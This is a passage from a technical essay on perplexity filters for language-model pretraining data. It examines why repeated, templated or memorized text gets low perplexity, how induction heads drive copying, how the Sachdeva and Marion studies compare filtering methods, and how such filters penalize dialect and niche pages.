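Marion and colleagues also varied how long the reference model had trained. After 250 steps, the choice of band and selection rate made little difference to the final models, so the ranking contained little information. After 1,000 steps, the rankings behaved much like those of a fully trained reference model: the middle band was best and the low band worst. They describe this as halving the reference model's training, but a full run took 8,000 steps by their own count, so 1,000 steps is an eighth and the result is stronger than they suggest. Sachdeva and colleagues saw scores change over a longer period. Their 800-million-parameter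 model ranked text much as a 60-million-parameter one did early in training, but the rankings diverged between 20,000 and 700,000 steps.

### Judging a perplexity filter by perplexity

Marion and colleagues used perplexity both to choose the training text and to evaluate the models trained on it. This is partly circular, and it affects what their results can show about each band.

Suppose a test set has equal amounts of easy, medium and hard text, and a model trained on everything has average losses of 2, 3 and 4 on the three parts. Its overall loss is 3 and its perplexity is about 20. If a model trained only on easy text has losses of 1.9, 3.4 and 4.7, its perplexity is about 28. These numbers are invented, but a real model trained on the low band would have the same problem, because most of the loss comes from harder text, which was rare in its training data. It would score poorly on perplexity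 even if easy text were the best training data for answering questions or writing code.

Dropping the low band, by contrast, worsens this measure only slightly, because a model can predict easy text fairly well without much training on it. Some of the low band's failure in Marion and colleagues' results therefore follows from how they measured success, but that does not explain why the middle band beat the full corpus.

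That comparison is biased against filtering because the test set is a sample of the unfiltered corpus, including the kinds of text that the filter removed. Only the model trained on the unfiltered corpus has been trained on the same mixture of text as the test set. Ankner and colleagues make this objection, and in their own experiments models trained on filtered data had 6% to 9% higher test perplexity than models trained on unfiltered data but did better on downstream benchmarks. More generally, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* warns against trusting perplexity to choose between models.

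Random selection preserves the mixture, which makes it hard to beat on held-out perplexity. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *AutoData* with an already well-curated corpus, ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token dataset that NVIDIA built from Common Crawl by clustering documents and reweighting the clusters. They selected about 2.6% of its 553 million documents, either at random or from the middle band of scores under Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. They measured the loss on held-out ClimbMix text in bits per byte, where lower is better.

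| Parameters in final model | Random selection | Middle band | Middle band worse by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.948 | 0.961 | 1.3% |
| 286 million | 0.848 | 0.864 | 1.9% |
| 537 million | 0.781 | 0.798 | 2.3% |
| 897 million | 0.735 | 0.755 | 2.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.706 | 0.727 | 3.0% |

The middle band lost at every model size, and by more as the models grew. Two differences from the 2023 study could account for this. Most of the bad text was probably gone from ClimbMix before Meng and colleagues scored it, so the filter had less to remove. They also kept only 2.6% of the text, while Marion and colleagues' gains came from keeping 30% or 50%. At 2.6%, the standard middle band runs only from about the 49th to the 51st percentile.

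*Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) selects training texts on which models with lower loss also tend to score higher on a downstream benchmark. It finds them using many existing language models' benchmark scores and their losses on a large set of texts, so it needs no pretraining runs of its own. It also does not have to assume that any particular band of perplexity is right.

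## Why repeated text gets a low perplexity

A reference model can predict a line of text almost perfectly if the same line appeared shortly before. The first time the line occurs, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The second time, the line is already in the context, the earlier text the model uses for its predictions, so copying it is usually a good guess. The second copy therefore has a lower loss per token than the first, even if the line is nonsense. Because perplexity is calculated from the average loss over all tokens, each further copy lowers the whole document's score.

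### One sentence, a hundred times

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how much easier a sentence becomes for a language model to predict each time it is repeated. They wanted to know why models often get stuck writing the same sentence over and over. People almost never do this, and in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

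The researchers made repetitive text themselves instead of waiting for a model to fall into a loop. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikitext-103, 1,000 from a collection of books, and 1,000 strings of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. They repeated each one 100 times, ran the repeated text through a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikitext-103, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For example, in "I love oranges. I love oranges.", they would compare the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first.

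After a single repetition, over 90% of tokens in all three sources were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability rose with further copies, then leveled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences that were fairly probable to begin with. Random strings started with probabilities near zero and also became more probable, but by less than real sentences did.

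These results don't convert directly into perplexities, because Xu and colleagues averaged the probabilities, while perplexity depends on the average of their logarithms. If half the tokens in a passage have a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the average probability is 0.5, which would suggest a perplexity of 2, but the actual perplexity is about 10. A few tokens that stay hard to predict can therefore keep a looped document's perplexity well above what the average probability suggests.

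### Bigger models and changing templates

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test on two Meta model families, OPT (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). Ten copies of a sentence were enough to greatly raise its probability in every model. In the smallest LLaMA, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.

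The probability of random strings also climbed from near zero to nearly 1, unlike in the earlier study. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because their models were larger and had trained on trillions of tokens instead of hundreds of millions. They put the earlier model at 150 million parameters, but Xu and colleagues report 750 million. The smallest OPT models are smaller than that, and Yan and colleagues found strong reinforcement in OPT models of every size, so training data may matter more than model size.

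Web pages often repeat a pattern rather than an exact line. A shop's listing might use the same labels for every product but change the name and price. To imitate this, Yan and colleagues kept some tokens of a sentence fixed and replaced the others with new random tokens in each copy, giving sequences like "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". When they fixed only two tokens, next to each other, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 after several copies. When other tokens separated the two, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance between them made little difference. The effect was stronger with more fixed tokens and with larger models.

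Repeated text may partly explain why the low-perplexity band made worse training data in Marion and colleagues' experiments as their reference models grew. A larger model gives repetitive and templated text lower scores, so more of it ends up at the bottom of the ranking. But this probably isn't the whole reason, because they had already used rules to remove the most repetitive documents.

Models learn to copy because names, places and technical terms recur within ordinary documents, so copying helps predict the text. In 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the likelier it was to appear again. They also trained three small models to predict the last quarter of 1,024-token passages from the first three quarters. One model was given the full text of the first three quarters. For another, they hid the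 tokens that would recur in the last quarter, and for the third they hid the same number of tokens at random. The model that could not use recurring tokens had the highest loss.

Repetitive training text probably strengthens a model's tendency to predict more repetition. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between the amount of repetition in a model's training data and how often it writes in loops. When they trained models with some of the attention to repeated words switched off, the loops became much rarer.

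### Induction heads

Part of this copying comes from components called attention heads. Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe a kind called an induction head, which completes patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the context and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

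This takes two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a page contains the made-up line "lantern invoice drum seven" and then begins to repeat it, getting as far as "lantern invoice".

1. In an earlier layer, a head copies information about each token into the token that follows it. The model's internal representation of "drum" now records that "invoice" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head looks for an earlier token whose record matches the current token, "invoice". It finds "drum".
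3. The induction head passes "drum" forward, which makes "drum" more probable as the next token.

None of these steps depends on what the words are or whether they appear in that order in any other text. Olsson and colleagues contrast this copying with memorizing a table of n-gram statistics, and they identify induction heads using repeated strings of random tokens. A reference model with these heads can copy gibberish that never occurred in its training data.

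The causal evidence is best for small models. When Olsson and colleagues disabled the induction heads in small attention-only transformers, the models benefited much less from earlier context. For large models they had mostly correlations, such as the heads appearing at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in the use of context. Yan and colleagues later intervened on a large model, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. When they prevented each token from attending to the one just before it, reinforcement became about ten times weaker. This is expected if copying depends on step 1, although blocking this attention could disrupt other things too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but based on the same principle.

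*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. With the token-copying heads disabled, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Nonsense has no meaning to paraphrase, so copying it depends on the token-copying heads. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) reports that induction heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 attend most strongly to a repeated item when its wording matches the first occurrence. Exact repetition should therefore lower perplexity more than repetition in different words.

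Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two kinds of loop in the open Pythia models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They gave the models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and had them continue with the most probable token at every step. The output fell into a loop in 82% of cases. They then pasted two copies of each looped passage into a new prompt and had the model continue. The model produced the same text, but its probabilities differed. They were high from the start when the model had entered the loop by itself, but when the copies came from the prompt, they started much lower and rose steeply over the first few copies. Some attention heads were active in both cases, and their contribution peaked once the context contained two identical copies. Other heads contributed strongly in only one case.

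A repetitive web page is more like the pasted prompt, because the model didn't write the repetition. The model is unlikely to predict the first copy well, but its predictions improve quickly on later copies.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarizes other 2025 work on what happens once a model starts looping. Induction heads come to dominate the model's output as other heads lose influence, and probability concentrates on the token that continues the loop. Certain neurons elsewhere in the network amplify the copying signal.

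Reference models are usually small, but that offers little protection. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the point in training at which induction heads form depends on how many sequences the model processes at once (the batch size) and how long they are, and does not depend on model size. Their formula for the number of training tokens needed is roughly

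N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the batch size and C is the sequence length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, this gives about 46 million tokens, and with 512 sequences about 407 million. The formula fit models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. A reference model trained on a few billion tokens, as Marion and colleagues' small ones were, should be well past this point.

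Aoyama and colleagues also found that the heads were stronger when more of the training sequences contained repeated pairs of tokens. The heads did not form when only 30% of sequences had repeats. Ordinary web text has plenty of repeats, so a reference model trained on it will almost certainly learn to copy.

Small models may even be more prone to loops in one respect. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) describes internal features associated with repetition. Strengthening these features increased repetition more in GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model, than in two larger and newer models. This doesn't contradict Yan and colleagues' finding that larger models copy templates better, because they measured the probability a model gives to text it receives, not what it writes.

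### A nonsense sentence in the middle band

The numbers in this example are invented, but they follow the pattern seen in these experiments, where the loss (negative log-likelihood) falls steeply and then levels off. Suppose the reference model's loss on a nonsense sentence is 6 nats per token the first time the sentence appears, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0025 for each token. (A nat is the unit of negative log-likelihood when the logarithm is natural.) The loss falls to 1.5 nats per token on the second copy, 0.4 on the third, and 0.1 on every later copy, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9.

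Suppose also that a developer keeps the middle 70% of a corpus by perplexity, and that this range runs from 7 to 60.

| Copies in the document | Sum of the copies' costs per token (nats) | Average cost per token (nats) | Perplexity | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.00 | 403 | No |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 42.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 7.9 | 2.63 | 13.9 | Yes |
| 4 | 8.0 | 2.00 | 7.4 | Yes |
| 5 | 8.1 | 1.62 | 5.1 | No |
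| 25 | 10.1 | 0.40 | 1.5 | No |

The filter correctly rejects the sentence when it appears once, because gibberish has a high perplexity, and when it appears 25 times, because repetition makes the perplexity too low. In between, the two effects offset each other, so a document with three copies gets the perplexity of an ordinary document and the filter keeps it.

A filter that keeps the low-perplexity band does much worse. It rejects the document with a single copy, accepts the others, and ranks the one with 25 copies best. A filter that keeps the middle band removes extreme repetition, which probably accounts for some of its advantage on raw web text. This filter still accepts nonsense repeated just often enough to have a perplexity near the median.

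Templated text can stay in the middle perplexity band however long it gets. Suppose 60% of the tokens on each line of a spam page belong to a fixed template, and the other 40% are random filler with a loss of 6 nats per token. After many lines, the loss on template tokens falls to 0.1 nats each, so the average loss is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 6 = 2.46 nats, and the perplexity settles at about 11.7. Adding another thousand lines won't push the page into the lowest band. This example assumes that the model predicts the template's tokens as well as those of an exact copy, which Yan and colleagues' results suggest is optimistic when only a few tokens stay fixed. A higher loss on template tokens would raise the perplexity, but it would still level off.

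The length of the repeated passage also matters, because a model can only copy what is in its context. One of Marion and colleagues' 2,048-token sequences holds about a hundred copies of a 20-token sentence. If a page repeats a 1,000-token article ten times, each sequence holds only about two copies, and its perplexity is about 39 using the figures above. If the whole page were scored at once, its perplexity would be about 2.4. A real model would probably need only part of the second copy to recognize the repetition, which would bring the two scores closer together.

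Developers who drop the text with the lowest perplexity often argue that the model has nothing left to learn from it. *SynthCoder* (2025) describes a filter for fine-tuning a code-completion model that discards the lowest and highest 5% of examples by perplexity, treating the lowest as knowledge the model has already mastered. This argument fails for repeated passages. The model predicts the second copy well only because the first is in front of it, and without the first copy, the second would be as hard to predict as the first was. Dropping repeated text is still sensible, but its low perplexity isn't evidence of what the model knows.

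### The same loop under a 5-gram model

The n-gram filters described earlier don't make this particular mistake, because a 5-gram model predicts each token from only the previous four. When a page repeats a ten-token sentence, the context for the first four tokens of each new copy includes the end of the previous copy. That combination is unlikely to occur in the model's training text, so the model falls back on shorter contexts. For the remaining six tokens, the context lies entirely within the new copy. The perplexity is therefore nearly the same for the second copy, the third and the hundredth.

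The perplexity of repeated text under a 5-gram model therefore depends on which text is repeated. "Click here to read more" is made of common word sequences, so its perplexity is low whether it occurs once or fifty times. Gibberish has a high perplexity however often it is repeated. A filter that keeps low-perplexity pages will reject repeated gibberish if it uses a 5-gram model, but may accept it if it uses a neural one. A filter using either kind of model will accept a repeated common phrase.

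Sachdeva and colleagues note that perplexity filters can select text that endlessly repeats the same phrases, and suggest that this happens because the word combinations are common. This explanation works well for a 5-gram model but is incomplete for a neural model, because Yan and colleagues' models assigned probabilities near 1 even to random strings of tokens, which are not common, after ten copies.

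Xu and colleagues contrasted their results with an earlier theoretical analysis of repetition, which assumed that a language model's next token depends only on the current one. Under that assumption, the fiftieth copy of a sentence would be no more probable than the second, but their experiments found that it was more probable.

Very short loops are an exception, because the repeating unit fits inside the four-token context. On a page that consists of the word "ha" a thousand times, the context is nearly always "ha ha ha ha", and the score depends on how often a fifth "ha" followed in the training text. If the training text included one page with 500 of them in a row, and no other run of four or more, this context would be followed by another "ha" 496 times and by the end of the page once. The model would give the next "ha" a probability above 0.99, and any page that repeats "ha" this many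 times would score close to the minimum of 1. This is a reason to train n-gram reference models on edited text like Wikipedia rather than on raw web pages.

Like the ROOTS team, the developers of *BhashaKritika* ran a separate rule against repetitive text alongside their 5-gram filter.

### Boilerplate the reference model has memorized

A page can get a very low perplexity without repeating anything. If the reference model was trained on thousands of copies of the same license terms or cookie notice, it may have memorized them and can then predict them from its parameters alone. That may be why Marion and colleagues' excerpts from the lowest-perplexity tenth, as ranked by their largest reference model, were all website terms and conditions.

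Suppose a model's loss is 4 nats on each of the first ten tokens of a 100-token notice, while it has too little text to recognize the notice, and 0.05 nats on each of the remaining 90. The total is 44.5 nats, the average is 0.445 per token, and the perplexity is about 1.6. That is almost the same as the perplexity of 25 copies of the nonsense sentence, even though the notice is grammatical and appears only once. Perplexity can't distinguish the two documents, but the losses on individual tokens can, because the loss falls after ten tokens in the notice and only after a full copy of the sentence in the repeated text.

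As with web spam, a reference model trained only on Wikipedia should give cookie notices a higher perplexity than one trained on Common Crawl. Deduplicating the reference model's training data should also help, because the model would see fewer copies of each notice. Neither change would help much with text that repeats within a document, since a model can copy from earlier in the document even if the text wasn't in its training data.

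Low perplexity is also weak evidence that a model has memorized something. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports that only 40% of the low-perplexity six-token stretches in a model's output had an exact match in its training data. The others may have been easy to predict, as many common phrases are. The study separately counted sequences that repeated the prompt, because copying from the context also produces low perplexity. Since the text came from the model, the 40% figure may not hold for web pages.

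### Where the claim about filtering comes from

Seo and colleagues write that perplexity often fails to distinguish repetitive or pattern-based noise from valid text, citing *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019). That paper is about how to generate good text with a language model. It doesn't filter a corpus or train a model on the looped text.

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods for choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and outputs the most probable one. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Nucleus sampling, which they proposed, does the same but leaves out the least probable tokens. They then computed the perplexity of each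 set under GPT-2 Large itself, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 candidates) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Nucleus sampling (0.95) | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Much of the low perplexity of greedy text (1.50) comes from the decoding method, so the figure is not a reliable measure of how badly a filter would misjudge a loop. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so its output would have a low perplexity even without loops. Beam search passages ended in a loop less than half as often and scored just as low. The text of a web page isn't chosen to be probable under the reference model, so its perplexity usually starts much higher, and it takes several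 copies to bring it down.

Another experiment in the same paper applies better to filtering, because the model did not choose the text, just as a reference model does not choose the pages it scores. Holtzman and colleagues repeated phrases and measured the probability of each new copy, which rose with every repetition for the vast majority of phrases. Phrase length made no difference, and the effect also held for phrases sampled at random instead of taken from human text. Xu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues later confirmed the pattern on thousands of sentences and on much larger models.

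A model that gives a low perplexity to the twentieth copy of a line has correctly predicted that the line will repeat. The error comes from treating a correct prediction as a sign of good text. Seo and colleagues instead attribute it to the model's unreliability on out-of-distribution text, which these experiments don't support. Unfamiliar text can also get misleading scores, but that is a separate problem, and a reference model trained on more varied data would still copy repeated lines.

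Perplexity ranks some of the noise in the table correctly. Pure sampling produced rambling, incoherent passages with a higher perplexity than human writing, and a filter that drops the high band would catch some of them. Human text lies between the two extremes. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, and so rarely write the most predictable thing. If so, extremely low perplexity is unusual for human writing, which gives some support to dropping both ends of the ranking. But this would not remove gibberish that has been repeated just enough times to fall in the middle. The three-copy document in the invented example scored 13.9, close to the 12.38 that GPT-2 Large gave to human text.

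Newer models also give repeated text a low perplexity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports the perplexities of a few generated passages under OLMo2-13B, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3. The two passages with the lowest perplexity were one made up of repetitions and one that was well formed but very simple. The passage with the highest perplexity was short and well formed, and used the word "carrot" to describe a sound.

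## Documents the score gets wrong in real corpora

Most of the evidence on repeated text comes from sentences that researchers copied on purpose. Sachdeva and colleagues looked at real web documents and describe three errors that perplexity filters make. The filters keep documents that repeat the same phrases over and over, keep fragments that make little sense without context, such as a question with no answer, and reject informative pages on niche subjects.

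The evidence is an appendix of 29 documents from C4, a web corpus of 184 billion tokens. It lists each document's perplexity under T5 models of five sizes and its score from Ask-LLM, a method introduced in the same paper. Ask-LLM asks an instruction-tuned language model whether a document would be useful for pretraining, and the score is the probability the model gives to "yes". The prompt describes a useful document as well formatted, with some usable knowledge of the world and nothing harmful, racist or sexist.

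The appendix gives all scores as percentiles, and a higher percentile means better text according to the scoring method used. A document at the 90th percentile for perplexity was more predictable than 90% of the corpus, so a filter that keeps the most predictable 20% keeps everything from the 80th percentile up.

### Checking the examples

| Document | Perplexity, smallest model | Perplexity, largest model | Ask-LLM, smallest model | Ask-LLM, largest model |
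|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log from a game server | 59 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| List of scientific references | 69 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| One citation in three formats | 98 | 97 | 87 | 100 |
| Plumber's advertisement | 77 | 95 | 86 | 20 |
| Fragment of a parent scolding a daughter | 63 | 88 | 5 | 6 |
| Networking device for Amiga computers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 98 |
| Photo exhibition about a river in Chennai | 3 | 2 | 21 | 84 |
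| Street art in Manchester | 16 | 50 | 8 | 97 |

Sachdeva and colleagues cite the server log and the reference list as their cases of endless repetition, but the scores only partly support them. The log repeats almost the same line throughout. With the smallest model it is at the 59th percentile, so a filter would accept it when keeping 60% of the corpus but not when keeping 40%. With the largest model it is at the 17th, so a filter would reject it even when keeping 80%. The reference list's scores follow the same pattern, but the part shown in the appendix has no repetition, only ordinary citations to papers on plant oils and packaging films.

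One page in the appendix gives the citation for a paper on network programming in three formats, one after another. The second and third versions add almost no information to the first. The page still scores between the 97th and 99th percentiles with all five models, probably because a model can copy the title and the authors' names from the first version when predicting the second. Ask-LLM also rates the page highly, and more so as its model gets larger, so asking a model about quality does not remove the error.

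The other is an advertisement that repeats the phrase "Plumber Leopold" in sentence after sentence, presumably for search engines. Its perplexity is above the 92nd percentile under each of the three largest models. A filter using any of them would keep it even if the filter kept only the most predictable tenth of C4.

Larger models ranked the advertisement better and the log worse, possibly because the log is full of timestamps and file paths, which stay hard to predict however large the model is. Percentiles are relative, so the log's rank would get worse if larger models improved more on everything else.

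All these filters keep the most predictable text. A filter that kept the middle half of the ranking, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, would correctly reject the repeated citation with all five models. But it would accept the reference list with four of them and the log with two.

Some of the examples of missing context are also weak. In their main text, Sachdeva and colleagues cite a short rant about children and a pair of event headlines, but both have fairly high perplexity. Depending on the model, the rant ranks between the 24th and 51st percentiles and the headlines between the 18th and 47th, where a higher percentile means lower perplexity. A filter that kept 40% of the corpus would therefore reject both with every model. The scolding fragment in the table is a better example, as is a string of lovelorn questions ("Won't you come back home to me?") that ranks between the 87th and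 97th percentiles. These passages score well because common words in common patterns are easy to predict, even when no reader could tell what the passage is about.

The evidence for the third error is the most consistent. The Amiga page and the page about the Chennai exhibition never rise above about the 3rd percentile, even with larger reference models. The exhibition page is a short paragraph with a founder's name, a cultural center and a street address, and a model has little chance of predicting any of these the first time they appear. The Manchester page, discussed in the main text, is a weaker example because it ranks near the median under the two largest models.

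Some of the rejected pages are not obviously worth keeping. One is marketing copy for a housing development in New Mexico, with hardly any facts beyond its location. Another describes an album by the rapper Anderson .Paak and ends with an unrelated sentence about Eminem. The smallest Ask-LLM model also rejected most of the niche pages, so a small model can give useful pages low scores whether it measures perplexity or is asked directly about their quality.

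Examples like these can show that an error is possible but not how often it happens, since 29 documents are a tiny fraction of C4's 364 million. Sachdeva and colleagues also chose them by their Ask-LLM scores, taking documents that all the Ask-LLM models scored high or low and documents to which the small and large models gave different scores. The appendix is therefore more useful for finding perplexity's mistakes than Ask-LLM's. A fair comparison would also need documents chosen for their perplexity scores, and readers who judged quality without knowing either score.

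The two rankings had almost no correlation in a more systematic comparison on 500,000 random documents. The methods clearly measure different things, but this doesn't show which one is better at choosing training text.

### Training on what each method keeps

Sachdeva and colleagues used each of 19 selection methods to keep 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of C4, then trained T5 models of 60 million and 800 million parameters on the selected text. They trained every model on 524 billion tokens, which is almost three passes over the whole corpus or about 14 passes over a fifth of it. They evaluated the models on 111 tasks, often after fine-tuning.

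They summarize the results in a measure called over-scaling. It expresses a model's gain or loss as a percentage of the gain from moving up to the next larger T5 model trained on all the data. A score of 100 means that better data was worth as much as the larger model, and 0 means that selection made no difference. These are the results with 20% of the corpus:

| Text kept | Over-scaling, 60M model | Over-scaling, 800M model | MMLU exam questions, 800M model | Question answering, 800M model |
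|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 40.7 | 73.0 |
| Random 20% | −0.2 | −6.5 | 43.3 | 70.1 |
| Perplexity filter, 20% | −7.8 | −32.7 | 38.1 | 69.0 |
| Ask-LLM, 20% | 4.2 | 33.0 | 43.6 | 77.1 |

Sachdeva and colleagues found that perplexity filtering did worse than discarding text at random, and that it hurt the larger model more. Ask-LLM, which asks an instruction-tuned model whether a document is useful for training, did better than training on the full corpus, even after discarding 90% of it. For the 800-million-parameter model, the two methods used scoring models of the same size, so the gap comes from the question and the instruction training rather than from extra capacity. When they trained the larger model, even the smallest Ask-LLM scorer beat perplexity filtering with a scorer of any size.

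The differences between methods look smaller in the individual scores than in the over-scaling figures. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, random selection scored 43.3 and Ask-LLM 43.6. The random sample also beat the full corpus by 2.6 points. Random selection doesn't make the text cleaner, so differences of two or three points on one benchmark may be noise. On a group of reasoning tests, Ask-LLM and the perplexity filter both scored 20.0, below the 21.6 of the model trained on the full corpus. Over-scaling averages a ratio across tasks, and when the larger model is barely better than the smaller one on a task, the denominator is close to zero and a small change becomes a large percentage.

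The perplexity result also applies only to filters that select for low perplexity, so it is not evidence against keeping the middle band. Marion and colleagues had already found that the low band made the worst training data, and this experiment gave the same result with a different corpus, different models, and downstream benchmarks instead of held-out perplexity.

The experiment also can't show which of the filter's two errors made the model worse. The filter kept repetitive pages like the plumber's advertisement and discarded niche ones like the Chennai page, and the resulting model did poorly. Separating the two effects would require removing the repetitive pages from the filtered corpus or restoring the niche ones, then training again.

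### Dialect, informal writing and other languages

The Chennai page scored badly because of its names, but unusual grammar or vocabulary can also cause a bad score. Specialist prose, source code and dialect use sequences that are rare in ordinary web text or on Wikipedia, and a reference model assigns rare sequences low probability whether or not they are correct.

A small share of improbable tokens can change a document's score. African American Language (AAL), the variety of English that many African Americans speak, uses habitual *be* for something a person does regularly, as in "He be driving". Suppose a reference model gives "be" a thousandth of the probability it would give "is" in the same place. One such token in every 20 multiplies the document's perplexity by the twentieth root of 1,000, about 1.41. A page that would have scored 45 with "is" scores about 64, and a filter with a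 limit of 60 discards it.

If the reference model is a neural network, this penalty should shrink in longer documents, because the model can pick up the pattern from earlier in the text, as it does with repeated phrases. A 5-gram model can't adapt, so it will penalize the fiftieth "He be" as much as the first.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) measured whose pages get low perplexity from CCNet's Wikipedia model. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted what the creators wrote about their interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on one other page from each site. Perplexity was below 268 for a tenth of these pages and above 2,226 for another tenth.

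In one study, removing the tenth of pages with the highest perplexity discarded 24% of pages from women's fashion sites and 23% from online shops. Keeping only the lowest tenth retained 24% of pages from legal sites, 20% from research and university sites, and 19% from religious sites. Among pages by individuals, the filter kept those of law clerks and litigators at the highest rates and removed those of jewelry designers and lighting designers most often. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score worse, though the relationship was weak.

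The filter behaved much like a language identifier. Across 50 topics, its average scores had a correlation of 0.86 with those of a classifier that estimates whether text is English, but only 0.38 with those of a classifier trained to recognize Wikipedia articles. Lucy and colleagues read some of the pages that got low English scores and found lists of product names and specifications, often from sites that had probably relied on pictures. A Wikipedia perplexity score seems to measure how much of a page is running English prose more than whether it covers encyclopedic subjects.

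Informal writing can score well under a perplexity filter. In one study, the filter gave individuals better scores than organizations in 94% of topics, though the researchers had guessed that organizations would score higher because they can pay editors. CCNet's developers found chatty blog comments in the tail of their corpus, but the two results are compatible. A personal website contains more full sentences than a comment thread, and both may contain more than a product catalog.

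The best-known study of bias in quality filters examined a classifier instead of a perplexity score. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, which estimates whether a text is more like books, Wikipedia and popular web articles than like random Common Crawl pages. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers.

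Newspapers from larger schools and from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. These effects were modest. The average score rose one percentage point with each doubling of local home values or each 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the school and neighborhood variables explained 14% of the variation between newspapers. Subject matter had larger effects, with opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food. Pieces that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower than those that didn't.

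Gururangan and colleagues also found that the classifier gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets. It rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower than Pulitzer-winning fiction and nonfiction, and lower than fan fiction. A perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia might have similar preferences, since both methods favor text that resembles their reference texts. But Lucy and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between a classifier and a perplexity filter that were both trained on Wikipedia.

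*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) tested 16 filters on web documents that a classifier had labeled as African American Language (AAL) and on an equal number labeled as White Mainstream English, the variety common in schools and newspapers. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the AAL documents. The 16 included an n-gram perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia, but most were language, toxicity and quality classifiers, so the total is weak evidence about perplexity in particular.

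Many of the labels may also be wrong. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check a sample of C4 documents that the same classifier had labeled as AAL. The speakers found features of AAL in only 23% of the documents to which the classifier had given a probability of 90% or more. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The filter test used documents above 80%, from another web corpus. If the labels were equally unreliable there, many filters may have been rejecting keyword lists, as a quality filter should. The test therefore can't show how strongly they penalize real dialect.

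African American Language (AAL) is scarce in training corpora. The classifier labeled 0.18% of documents as AAL in RedPajama-V2, which has little filtering, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. The corpora also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to filtering alone.

A high perplexity score is less clearly a mistake when the text is in another language. Seo and colleagues argue that a few Chinese pages in an English corpus are effectively noise, because a model won't see enough of them to learn Chinese. They tested this with their own filter, which uses token frequencies instead of perplexity. When they added Chinese Wikipedia text equal to 1% of the English corpus, the filter marked nearly all of it as noise, but it began to accept the Chinese text as they added more. Their argument is reasonable for an English model, but it doesn't justify discarding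 text in a small language from a multilingual corpus, where a model may need every page to learn that language.

The score may also be wrong for pages that mix languages. Lucy and colleagues found that English identifiers gave low scores to websites from much of Asia, partly because the pages included translations and partly because the identifiers mistook English text with local names for another language. The perplexity filter ranked topics much as an English identifier did, so it may well reject some of the same pages.

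### Noise that the reference model has never seen

Valid text in a strange style tends to get too high a perplexity score, while unfamiliar noise can score high, middling or low. Training corrects a model's predictions only in contexts that occur in its training text. In other contexts, the model still has to divide a total probability of 1 among the possible next tokens, and how it does so depends on what it learned from other text.

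A perplexity filter with an upper limit will remove completely random text. If every token is drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can predict the text with an average perplexity below 50,000. Noise gets a lower score only if it has some regularity that the model can use, and most noise on the web does.

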